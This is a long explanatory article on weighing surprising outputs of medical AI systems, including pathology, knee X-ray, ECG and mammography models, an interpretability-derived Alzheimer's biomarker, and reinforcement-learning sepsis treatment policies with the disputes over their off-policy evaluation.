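Unexpectedly, three of the eleven measurements that contributed reliably to the model described the stroma. A model using only those three predicted survival in Vancouver about as well as the full one. Beck and colleagues concluded that the stroma was more informative than the epithelium, because the P value was 0.004 for the three stromal features and 0.02 for the eight epithelial ones. But both results are significant, and comparing two P values doesn't test which set predicts better. It is safer to conclude that the stroma carries information that the standard grade leaves out.

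Two of the stromal features make some biological sense. Patients did worse if the stroma contained dark nuclei, which suggest inflammation, and earlier research had linked inflammation to a poor outcome. They did better if the stroma formed large separate blocks, as it does in a normal breast. The third feature measured how much spindle-shaped nuclei bordered round ones. More contact between them was associated with shorter survival, and the researchers did not know why.

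The Vancouver test was also not fully independent. The researchers had trained the tissue-sorting step partly on 51 Vancouver images, although they left those patients out of the survival test. When they trained that step on Dutch images alone, survival no longer differed significantly between the Vancouver patients the model rated high-risk and those it rated low-risk. The score was unstable too. Each image showed a tissue core 0.6 millimetres wide, and two cores from the same patient received the same rating, high or low risk, in 69% of cases. If 22% of the cores were high-risk, as 22% of the Vancouver patients were, chance alone would produce about 66% agreement. The finding about stroma is therefore much firmer than any single patient's score, and a physician surprised by a score would have had good reason to ask for more tissue.

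### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Radiologists measure knee arthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Some researchers have attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the grade might also miss causes inside the knee.

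In 2021, a group from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago, Berkeley and Microsoft tested this by training a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score, rather than the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. The reasoning, according to slides published by the National Academies, was that if an image of the knee predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee. The data came from 4,172 people who had arthritis or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 X-rays and tested it on 11,320 X-rays of 1,295 other participants.

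On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score. The network's scores also accounted for more of the gaps by income and education than the grades did.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain (points) | Share explained by standard grade | Share explained by network |
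|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

Since networks can recognise race in chest X-rays, this one might have recognised Black patients from their knees and simply predicted more pain for them, which would also appear to explain the gap. But the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, and did so better than the standard grade. The most convincing check was to retrain the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn to associate being Black with pain. It still explained roughly a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the standard grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples explained 4.9 times as much as the standard grade on average. The extra could come from signs of disease that are more common in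 Black patients, but this comparison can't rule out some contribution from race itself.

Nobody knows which features of the knee the network used. Known X-ray features accounted for 73% of the variation in its score, leaving 27% unexplained. The score was also a weak predictor of an individual's pain, accounting for 16% of the variation between patients, compared with 10% for the standard grade. The test patients came from the same research project as the training patients, so this was not external validation.

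The finding could matter for surgery, because surgeons more often replace knees with a bad grade. Among Black patients, using the network's score instead would raise the share of knees classified as having both severe pain and severe disease from 11% to 22%. The study could not show whether an operation would relieve the pain in those additional knees. The network's score is a good reason to doubt the old grade, but the evidence doesn't yet justify replacing the grade with it.

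### Heart tracings that gave false alarms

Doctors judge the heart's pumping strength by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported on a neural network trained to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less from an ordinary ECG. They developed it using ECGs and echocardiograms from 44,959 patients and tested it on another 52,870, where its AUC was 0.93. Many patients it flagged had echocardiograms that showed no such weakness, so these results were counted as errors. Those patients later developed weak heart function at 4.1 times the rate of patients with a negative result (95% confidence interval, 3.3 to 5.0). Paul Friedman, who helped lead the work, said the network was "presumably" detecting subtle electrical changes that come before the muscle weakens.

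The cut-off explains only part of the surprise. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* notes that 59% of the false positives had an ejection fraction between 35% and 49%, so their hearts were already somewhat weak. However, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* describes the later disease as occurring in people with a normal ejection fraction. The same review lists many other ECG models whose false positives had a worse prognosis, and calls people who seem healthy but are likely to fall ill "previvors".

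*Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* (Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-year follow-up of 1,007 London patients whose ECGs were analysed by a model that Eko Health had adapted from Mayo's. The echocardiogram showed an ejection fraction of at least 50% in 832 patients, but the model flagged 206 of them. Of those flagged, 27.2% died or had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 11.9% of the other 626. The hazard ratio was 2.52, but it fell to 1.71 after adjustment for age, kidney disease, diabetes and other conditions, so much of the warning was available from the patients' notes. Of the 56 flagged patients who had an event, 42 died, from any cause, and only 13 of the 206 were admitted to hospital with heart failure, so the model may partly be detecting general ill health.

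A false positive for one disease can also be a sign of another. *Artificial Intelligence–Driven Electrocardiogram Screening for Asymptomatic Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Rhee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Korean model on 60,711 ECGs from health check-ups in Seoul. The model flagged 377 people, 29 of whom had the weak heart function it was meant to detect. Of the other 348, only 57 had a completely normal echocardiogram. A third had coronary artery disease, such as damage from an old heart attack, whereas 2.1% of everyone without weak heart function had a history of it. Some of those patients presumably already knew about their disease, so the flag would have been of little use to them. The model's maker paid for the study and employed most of the researchers.

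Follow-up from routine records has a further weakness, because the records contain a second echocardiogram mainly for patients whose doctors had a reason to order one. *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB* examined the same Korean model in patients with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Weak heart function later appeared in 38% of the patients with false-positive results and 8.5% of those the model had correctly cleared. The median follow-up was only 117 days, which suggests that many of these patients were already being closely monitored. Both percentages are probably higher than they would be if every patient had returned for a scan.

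The network's original task, detecting a low ejection fraction, now has strong support. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* reports an AUC of 0.92 for this task in 13,960 patients at four American sites. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised trials from the United States, Taiwan and Nigeria with 37,467 participants. Giving clinicians the AI's result led to 36% more new diagnoses, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. In the two trials that could measure it, referrals for echocardiograms did not rise significantly. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because clinicians knew whether they had the AI's help.

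These trials measured how many weak hearts doctors found, not whether treating someone with a positive ECG and a normal echocardiogram prevents heart failure. A cardiologist who sees that combination has reasonable grounds to repeat the echocardiogram later, but little evidence for starting a drug.

### Mammograms that radiologists cleared

Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that one group suggested longer follow-up might show some of AI's apparent false positives on mammograms to have been early detections. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study*, describes research on 31,394 women in which three algorithms could have flagged between 12.7% and 17% of breast cancers ten years before diagnosis. These percentages have to be compared with the share of healthy women flagged, because a program that flagged one woman in eight at random would also catch about 12.5% of future cancers.

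The position of the AI's mark is more informative. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* describes mammograms taken four years before diagnosis on which AI had marked the place where the cancer later appeared (26 examinations for one model and 27 for another). Radiologists reviewed them again and classed 89% in each group as normal or as showing only a minimal, non-specific sign. Even years later, they could find little to act on, so the original radiologists had not been careless. It is still unclear what the models detected.

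Checking the position of the AI's mark can also show that it missed the cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined 18 cancers that doctors found after a negative screening mammogram, in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. The tool had given 10 of those mammograms an intermediate or elevated risk score, but it had marked the eventual cancer in only 3. In the other 7 it had marked a different part of the breast. Judging by the scores alone would therefore have credited the tool with 10 early detections instead of 3.

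Even when an AI marks the wrong spot on a mammogram, its estimate of the woman's general risk might be correct. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* (2026) reports that scores rose gradually for years in women who developed cancer, then steeply in the last two years, and stayed flat in women who didn't. The steep rise may come from a growing tumour, while the earlier differences may come from a breast more prone to cancer.

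Radiologists' false positives follow a similar pattern to AI's. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2023) found that women in Sweden had a raised risk of breast cancer for up to 20 years after a radiologist's false positive. *Choice of Assessment and Subsequent Risk of Breast Cancer* reports about double the later risk after one false positive, and cites research showing that missed tumours can't account for all of the increase. To show that an AI has found something new, researchers need to compare the women it falsely flagged with women radiologists falsely flagged, as well as with women everyone cleared.

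The ScreenTrustMRI trial went further by acting on the AI's result. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that, among women with a negative mammogram whom an AI rated as high-risk, those who had an additional MRI had less than a fifth the rate of "early detection failure" of those who didn't. This is much stronger support than a correlation in old records because it shows what happens when doctors respond to the surprising result. However, catching cancers earlier doesn't necessarily prevent deaths, and MRI can find some tumours that would never have caused harm.

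### Opening a trained model to find a biomarker

The C-Path researchers could see which measurements their model used. Large neural networks have no such list, but researchers have begun to extract candidate signs of disease from them. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Goodfire examined Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters that the company Prima Mente had built to analyse fragments of DNA in the blood. Prima Mente had used it to detect Alzheimer's disease in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

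Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the diagnostic model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Goodfire then estimated how strongly each feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected the most important signal to be methylation, a chemical tag on DNA that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's.

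They then tested the idea without Pleiades by fitting a logistic regression to 11 measurements of fragment length in particular regions of the genome, selected from 2,478 candidates. In a separate group of 25 people, its AUC was 0.78. Similar models based on methylation or on the cells the DNA came from reached 0.55 and 0.54, and a combination of all three types of measurement reached 0.84. The fragment-length result is biologically plausible because DNA in a cell is wound around proteins, and the lengths of the fragments in the blood partly reflect how it was wound and how the cell died. The final classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it may not be a general sign of neurodegeneration.

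The AUC of 0.78 comes from only 25 people, though, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95. The interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps with it, so fragment length may not be the better predictor. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may matter only because it correlates with something else, such as how a clinic collected its samples. GEN reports an 89% success rate for Pleiades in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, but that figure measures the whole model's accuracy and doesn't show why it works. Fragment length is a candidate biomarker, and its main advantage is that another laboratory can now measure it directly in more patients.

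### Why the training target matters

In all these cases, the evidence came from something other than a physician's reading of the same image or tracing. Researchers trained C-Path to predict survival, the knee network to predict patients' reports of pain, and the ECG network to predict echocardiogram results. For mammograms, researchers compared the model's marks with cancers diagnosed later. Each model could therefore be right when a competent reader of the same image or tracing was wrong.

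A model that learns only from physicians' labels has less room for this. If r is the label and x the image, training pushes the output towards

f(x) ≈ average of r among images like x

A model trained on radiologists' readings can still be useful when it disagrees with a radiologist, because the average of many readings may be better than one tired person's. But a sign that no physician takes into account doesn't affect the labels, so training on them doesn't teach the model to use it. A network that copied the Kellgren–Lawrence grade perfectly would have explained 9% of the racial gap in knee pain, the same as the grade itself. Developers often use physicians' labels anyway. According to the National Academies slides, every hospital stores X-rays with a radiologist's interpretation, while X-rays with a record of the patient's pain are much harder to find.

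Training a model on outcomes such as death avoids relying on physicians' labels, but treatment affects those outcomes and can mislead the model, as with the asthma rule. A plausible mechanism other than treatment is therefore valuable support for a surprising output, though it is weak evidence on its own.

### How often such surprises are right

Published successes can't show how often surprising outputs are correct, because researchers write papers about the unexpected patterns that later evidence supports and tend to drop the rest. Companies also have a reason to publicise their successes.

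The effect can be large even if everyone is honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers find 1,000 unexpected patterns and 20 of them are real. A test in new patients confirms 80% of the real patterns and, by chance, 5% of the others. That makes 16 real patterns and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the confirmed patterns are real. If the researchers test those 65 again in another independent group, about 13 real patterns and 2 or 3 false ones will remain, and about 84% will be real. One successful test of a pattern chosen from thousands of measurements is therefore fairly weak support. Even the 84% is optimistic, because a spurious cue present in every hospital will pass each test.

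The share of alerts that prove correct is easier to find for a single model, because researchers can count all its alerts. In Seoul, 7.7% of the flags for weak heart function were correct. In two of the randomised trials, about 20% and 34% of the flagged patients who had an echocardiogram had a low ejection fraction. For one mammography tool, Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports 3,625 false positives in the elevated-risk category and 7,365 in the intermediate one. Some of those women will later develop cancer, as some women do after any false positive. A radiologist who hears only about these later cancers would greatly overestimate the chance that the next unexpected mark is a tumour.

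## Treatment advice learned from past decisions in intensive care

When an AI marks a spot on a mammogram, a biopsy or a later scan can show whether the spot was a tumour. Treatment advice can't be checked this way. Suppose a physician gives a patient with sepsis two litres of fluid, although an AI recommended one litre and earlier use of a drug to raise blood pressure. Whether the patient lives or dies, nobody can see what would have happened under the AI's plan.

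Comparing groups of past patients has the same problem as the asthma rule, though often in the opposite direction. Physicians give the strongest drugs to the sickest people, so a drug that saves lives can appear to increase deaths. A randomised trial avoids this problem, but no hospital could run a trial for every dose at every hour of an illness. Reinforcement learning is attractive because it uses existing records to search for a whole sequence of treatment decisions, but it is hard to find out whether the resulting advice is good.

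### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls, and physicians raise it with intravenous fluid, which fills the circulation, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Physicians vary widely in how much of each they give. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to look for better doses (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). They developed the system on 17,083 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a Boston database, and tested it on 79,073 stays from other American hospitals.

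The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps. A clustering program used 48 variables from each step, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign the patient to one of 750 states. The researchers sorted the treatment in each step into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, giving 25 possible combinations. A stay scored 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if the patient had died.

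The computer then counted how often patients in state s moved to state s′ after treatment a. These counts give the transition probabilities T, from which it calculated the value V of each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

R is the reward for reaching a state, and the factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose 80% of patients in some state survive after one combination of doses and 90% after another. Ignoring the discount, the first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 points and the second 80, so the policy recommends the second. Most treatments lead to another state of illness rather than straight to survival or death, so the computer repeats the calculation until the values settle.

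With 750 states and 25 treatments, there are 18,750 pairs to learn about. The training set had 13,666 stays averaging about 14 steps, or roughly ten steps per pair on average. Choosing the treatment with the best results from many small samples also tends to favor treatments whose patients did well by chance. In a simplified case where all 25 treatments have the same true mortality of 20% and ten patients receive each one, the chance that at least one treatment shows no deaths is about 94%, and the computer would recommend it. Komorowski and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times and by testing the policy on other patients.

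On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians gave. Patients in the test hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and following the recommendations would have raised this to 30%. Physicians' vasopressor doses closely matched the recommended ones 58% of the time, but given how rarely patients received these drugs, most of the matches must have been times when the physician gave none and the AI Clinician recommended none.

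### Estimating the results of a policy that nobody followed

To evaluate the policy without treating anyone, the researchers used a form of off-policy evaluation called weighted importance sampling. It gives more weight to past stays in which physicians happened to do what the policy recommends. The weight of stay i is a product over its steps:

wᵢ = Π [probability that the policy chooses aₜ in state sₜ] / [probability that physicians choose aₜ in state sₜ]

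The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the rewards Gᵢ that the patients actually earned:

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the policy always recommends a single treatment, one departure from it makes the product zero, and the stay is excluded from the estimate. If physicians match the policy at 30% of steps, independently each time, the share of five-step stays that match throughout is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. In a database of 36,872 such stays, only about 90 would count. If 18 of those 90 patients died, the estimated mortality would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 28%, which is too wide to detect most plausible benefits. With 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, only one stay in 21 million would match throughout.

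For the evaluation, Komorowski and colleagues softened the policy so that it chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 treatments 1% of the time. This gives every stay some weight, but the weight drops sharply when physicians departed from the policy. If the 1% is split equally among the 24 and physicians are equally likely to choose either treatment, a step that departs from the policy carries about 2,400 times less weight than one that follows it, so a few stays can still determine the result.

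By this method, physicians' treatment in the test hospitals scored 56.9 points and the AI policy 84.5. If the discount is ignored, these scores correspond to mortality of about 22% and 8%. An estimate this favourable is a reason to look for faults in the method. Cutting mortality by nearly two-thirds would be an extraordinary result from adjusting two familiar treatments, especially since, according to the paper, attempts to develop new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had failed for 10 to 15 years.

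The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients who had received doses close to the recommended ones and rose as the gap widened. This is weak evidence for the recommendations, because very sick patients tend to need large and changing doses, so their doses may differ more from any recommendation and they may also die more often. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) later trained two policies on the Boston records, one of which recommended vasopressors 38% of the time and the other 24%. For each policy, mortality was lowest where physicians' doses matched its recommendations. Jia and colleagues took this as support for both policies, but the policies conflict, and physicians can't use this result to choose between them.

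Newer systems have the same difficulty. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses a policy for ventilator settings that researchers in Seoul and the United States published in October 2026. Patients whose care resembled the policy's advice had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in the Korean validation group and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. Nobody had assigned them to that care, so they may have done better because they were easier to treat.

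More data do not necessarily solve the problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. Importance sampling left an effective sample of 0.21% of the patients, so the researchers relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, in which a computer learns to predict the total reward that would follow each choice. Following standard practice, they found a small improvement that was barely statistically significant (P = 0.048). Adding a reward for an intermediate outcome produced a larger improvement with a P value of 0.0002, which a reader could easily have mistaken for strong evidence. A cruder method, which assumes the learned policy's own predictions are correct, gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger than fitted Q-evaluation. For the same patients, the apparent benefit depended heavily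 on the researchers' choice of reward and method.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In the original paper, Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their model and, for comparison, evaluated a policy of giving no fluid and no vasopressor to anyone. In most versions, this zero-drug policy scored higher than the physicians. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) discussed this result in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Withholding both treatments from everyone with sepsis can't be better than normal care, so they suspected that the evaluation was flawed.

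For example, suppose 60% of patients are mildly ill, receive neither treatment and have a mortality of 5%. The other 40% are severely ill, receive treatment and have a mortality of 40%. Overall mortality is 19%, so the physicians score 62 points. The zero-drug policy scores 90 because only the mildly ill patients match it. The method leaves out the severely ill and has no information about what would happen to them without treatment.

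In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) gave much the same explanation. They argued that the AI policy couldn't be benefiting from the same effect, because it recommended more vasopressor than physicians gave, and a bias towards untreated patients would have led it to recommend nothing. This shows that the AI policy doesn't simply reproduce the zero-drug policy, but not that the stays matching the AI policy are typical. Some patients on low doses may also be healthier than average, and a policy could score well by matching physicians on those patients while giving untested advice about the rest.

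Jeter and colleagues also pointed out that physicians' scores include patients who died despite the best available care, whereas the AI policy's score hardly counts such a patient if the policy recommended something different. The reply accepted that "little inference can be drawn" where the physician and the policy differ, but added that this holds whichever of them was right. For a physician facing a surprising recommendation, this is the most important concession in the exchange, because it means the evaluation is least informative about cases in which the physician and the AI disagree.

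The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, physicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues offered this as reassurance that the system avoids treatments almost never used in practice, but in the other 237 states, at most 5% of past decisions matched the advice. They also showed that their model could simulate patients with a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. That simulation used the physicians' treatment choices, so it tested whether the model could reproduce past outcomes, not whether it could predict the results of different care.

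Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They published the chart of one patient whose mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries, stayed below the recommended 65 millimetres of mercury for hours while their policy advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and a single, hand-picked patient. The patient's real physicians had also tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. The chart is therefore weak evidence about the original system.

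The criticism of the four-hour steps is harder to dismiss. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step after a nurse starts the drug. The averaged record then shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor and did well, and a model could learn to recommend the drug for patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that four hours is coarse and called it a first compromise between the available data and the need to follow rapid changes. Their original paper mentions a related problem, that some laboratory results reached the AI Clinician earlier than they would have reached a physician.

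The two groups also disagreed about what the system should be rewarded for. Jeter and colleagues thought a system rewarded only for survival at 90 days would fail to learn the basic link between low blood pressure and treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving short-term measurements can worsen survival, and that earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets. Their argument is stronger in principle, since survival matters more to patients than a blood-pressure reading. But a single reward at the end of a long stay makes it hard for the computer to work out which of many decisions affected the outcome.

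Finally, Jeter and colleagues questioned the external validation. Only 2.3% of the 3.3 million patients in the test database reached the final analysis. Komorowski and colleagues replied that many patients did not have sepsis and that many hospitals did not record drug infusions reliably. More worryingly, giving 1.2 litres less fluid than recommended nearly doubled mortality in Boston but made no difference elsewhere. They attributed this partly to the small Boston test set. They also disclosed a flaw in how the original paper had matched doses to outcomes. It counted a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little as having been treated exactly as recommended.

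Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device, and they and their critics agreed that it needed testing before clinical use. The critics showed that the published estimate could not establish that the system's advice is better than physicians' care, but neither group showed that the advice is harmful.

The same kind of records contain another misleading pattern. Physicians reduce vasopressors when a patient recovers, but they also stop them when a patient is dying and the family and staff decide on comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records often have no label to distinguish these decisions. A model trained to imitate them could learn to withdraw the drug from a deteriorating patient who still wants full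 treatment. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to remove such cases by excluding patients whose vasopressors stopped at the end of the data and who died within 24 hours, but that rule would miss patients who lived a little longer.

### Adding safety rules

Nobody can observe the outcome of untried advice, but researchers can at least check whether it breaks rules that clinicians already accept. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards for the AI Clinician. The group included three of the system's original developers. They counted how often physicians had taken each hazardous action in 984,269 recorded data points and how often the AI Clinician would have recommended it. The central venous pressure in the table is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

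| Hazardous decision | Data points where it could arise | Physicians' rate | AI compared with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 53.7% | Fewer |
| The highest vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2.5% | Fewer |
| No fluid despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% | No significant difference |
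| The highest fluid dose despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37.4% | Fewer |

Some of this follows from the general direction of the advice. A policy that gives more vasopressor will leave low blood pressure untreated in fewer patients, and one that gives less fluid will overload fewer patients. The physicians' high rates of "hazardous" decisions may also include some sound ones. Physicians who left low pressure untreated tended to have patients with less organ failure, and may have judged correctly that the patient could tolerate it.

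Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. Physicians made 21,489 such decisions, compared with 20,079 for the original AI Clinician and 18,929 for the retrained one, 12% fewer than the physicians. The retrained system still recommended a hazardous action at 1.9% of all data points. A penalty only makes the program less likely to recommend an action, but a hospital could block that action completely with a separate check.

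The off-policy estimates in this study are hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the physicians 0. If the scale still ran from −100 for death to 100 for survival, a score of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, whereas about 19% of patients in the dataset had died within 90 days. The counts of hazardous decisions are more useful because they don't depend on estimating what would have happened to the patients.

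Jia and colleagues examined a different danger, sudden changes in dose. The blood concentration of norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, halves within seconds or minutes, so physicians raise and lower the dose gradually. A large increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm, and a sudden stop can make blood pressure collapse. A policy that is based only on the patient's current state, and not on the previous dose, can recommend such abrupt changes. Its advice can go from no drug to the maximum dose when the patient moves between two similar states.

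Jia and colleagues trained such a policy with a neural network and tested it on the records of 2,160 patients. They counted the patients whose dose changed in one step between no vasopressor and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the typical value in the highest dose range. Physicians had made such a change in 57 patients, or 2.6%, while the learned policy recommended one in 756, or 35%. The researchers then gave the network information about the previous dose and penalised large jumps during training, which lowered the number to 170 patients, or 7.9%. The revised policy was much safer by this measure, but its rate was still three times that of the physicians.

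Their off-policy evaluation gave the first policy a higher value than the modified one, so a hospital choosing on estimated value alone would have picked the policy that recommended drastic jumps for a third of its patients. An intensive-care physician would probably have recognised the danger immediately, which is a good reason to have clinicians review a policy's advice step by step before anyone relies on a summary score.

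### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

OVISS addresses only when to start vasopressin in septic shock, a narrower question than the one the AI Clinician addresses. In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low despite fluid, and physicians start norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin if norepinephrine isn't enough, but they don't give a definite point at which to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained the OVISS policy on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025). For each hour of the first five days of shock, the policy recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting.

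They validated the policy on 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for far more patients than physicians did, and usually at an earlier stage of illness. The table gives medians for the hour in which physicians started vasopressin or the policy recommended it. The organ-failure score runs from 0 to 24, and blood lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen.

| | Physicians | OVISS |
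|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours after the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (millimoles per litre) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when their physicians' decisions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. About 41% of the patients in the external data died. If the association were entirely causal, an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower that mortality to roughly 36%, which would be a major advance. Three simple rules, including starting vasopressin whenever lactate exceeded 4, were associated with worse survival than physicians' actual practice.

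But among 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and who eventually received it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour, so much of the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. OVISS has no data on how quickly teams brought the infection under control. Teams that do this quickly may also start vasopressin early, so some of the benefit of faster infection control could be wrongly attributed to the policy.

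Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. Their E-value was 1.46, meaning that a factor associated with a 1.46-fold increase in both death and the relevant treatment choice could explain the whole result. The largest spurious risk ratio that such a factor can produce is

(1.46 × 1.46) / (1.46 + 1.46 − 1) = 1.11

which is about the size of the OVISS effect after an approximate conversion from odds to risks. The same calculation for the weaker end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives about 1.27, so an even weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. Associations of this size are common in medicine. The researchers also ran tests designed to reveal hidden bias, such as whether agreement with the policy predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. These found no significant association, which is mildly reassuring.

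The result also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Lowering the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.95 weakened the odds ratio to 0.91, with a confidence interval that included no effect. A real benefit of early vasopressin should not depend on whether the analysis uses one-hour or two-hour steps, although longer steps could make the benefit harder to detect.

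The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical review by an intensive-care website, questions the reward, which gave a point for each hour a patient survived in intensive care and subtracted 20 points for a death. Leaving aside the smaller rewards, a patient who recovered enough to leave for a ward after 24 hours earned the same 24 points as one who died after 44 hours. According to ICU Management & Practice (2025), starting vasopressin immediately reduces the need for norepinephrine, so the reward for lowering the norepinephrine dose could give the policy points for replacing one drug with the other even if the patient was no better off.

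The reviewer adds that the training method did not penalise the policy for recommending actions that no physician had taken in a given state. The AI Clinician had at least been restricted to treatments that appeared in the data. The reviewer was still enthusiastic about testing such a policy on real patients if a clinician checked its decisions. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before bedside use.

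### Trials of earlier vasopressin

No randomised trial of the OVISS policy appears to have reported results. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. Unless they randomly assign patients or physicians to its advice, they will still be comparing unlike patients. How physicians respond to the advice would also matter, a subject that Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) examined in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

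Trials have begun to address the simpler question of whether to start vasopressin earlier. The *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, run by Intermountain Health Care in the United States, has enrolled 2,050 patients to compare a higher and a lower threshold for starting the drug. A smaller trial, *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock*, assigns 300 patients to two groups. Physicians see a computer prompt when the norepinephrine dose is between 10 and 20 micrograms per minute in one group, and between 20 and 35 in the other. Both trials use fixed dose ranges rather than the OVISS rule.

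The evidence so far is discouraging for early vasopressin. ICU Management & Practice had described observational research in which starting vasopressin within six hours was associated with 31% lower odds of death, but *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality. Supporters of OVISS could reply that its benefit comes from choosing the right moment for each patient, which a fixed threshold doesn't test. The OVISS finding that simple rules did badly is consistent with this. But the OVISS policy gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, mostly at lower norepinephrine doses than usual, so it relies heavily on early treatment helping patients in general. If early treatment doesn't, the benefit has to come almost entirely from fine differences in timing, which the existing records are poorly suited to measure.

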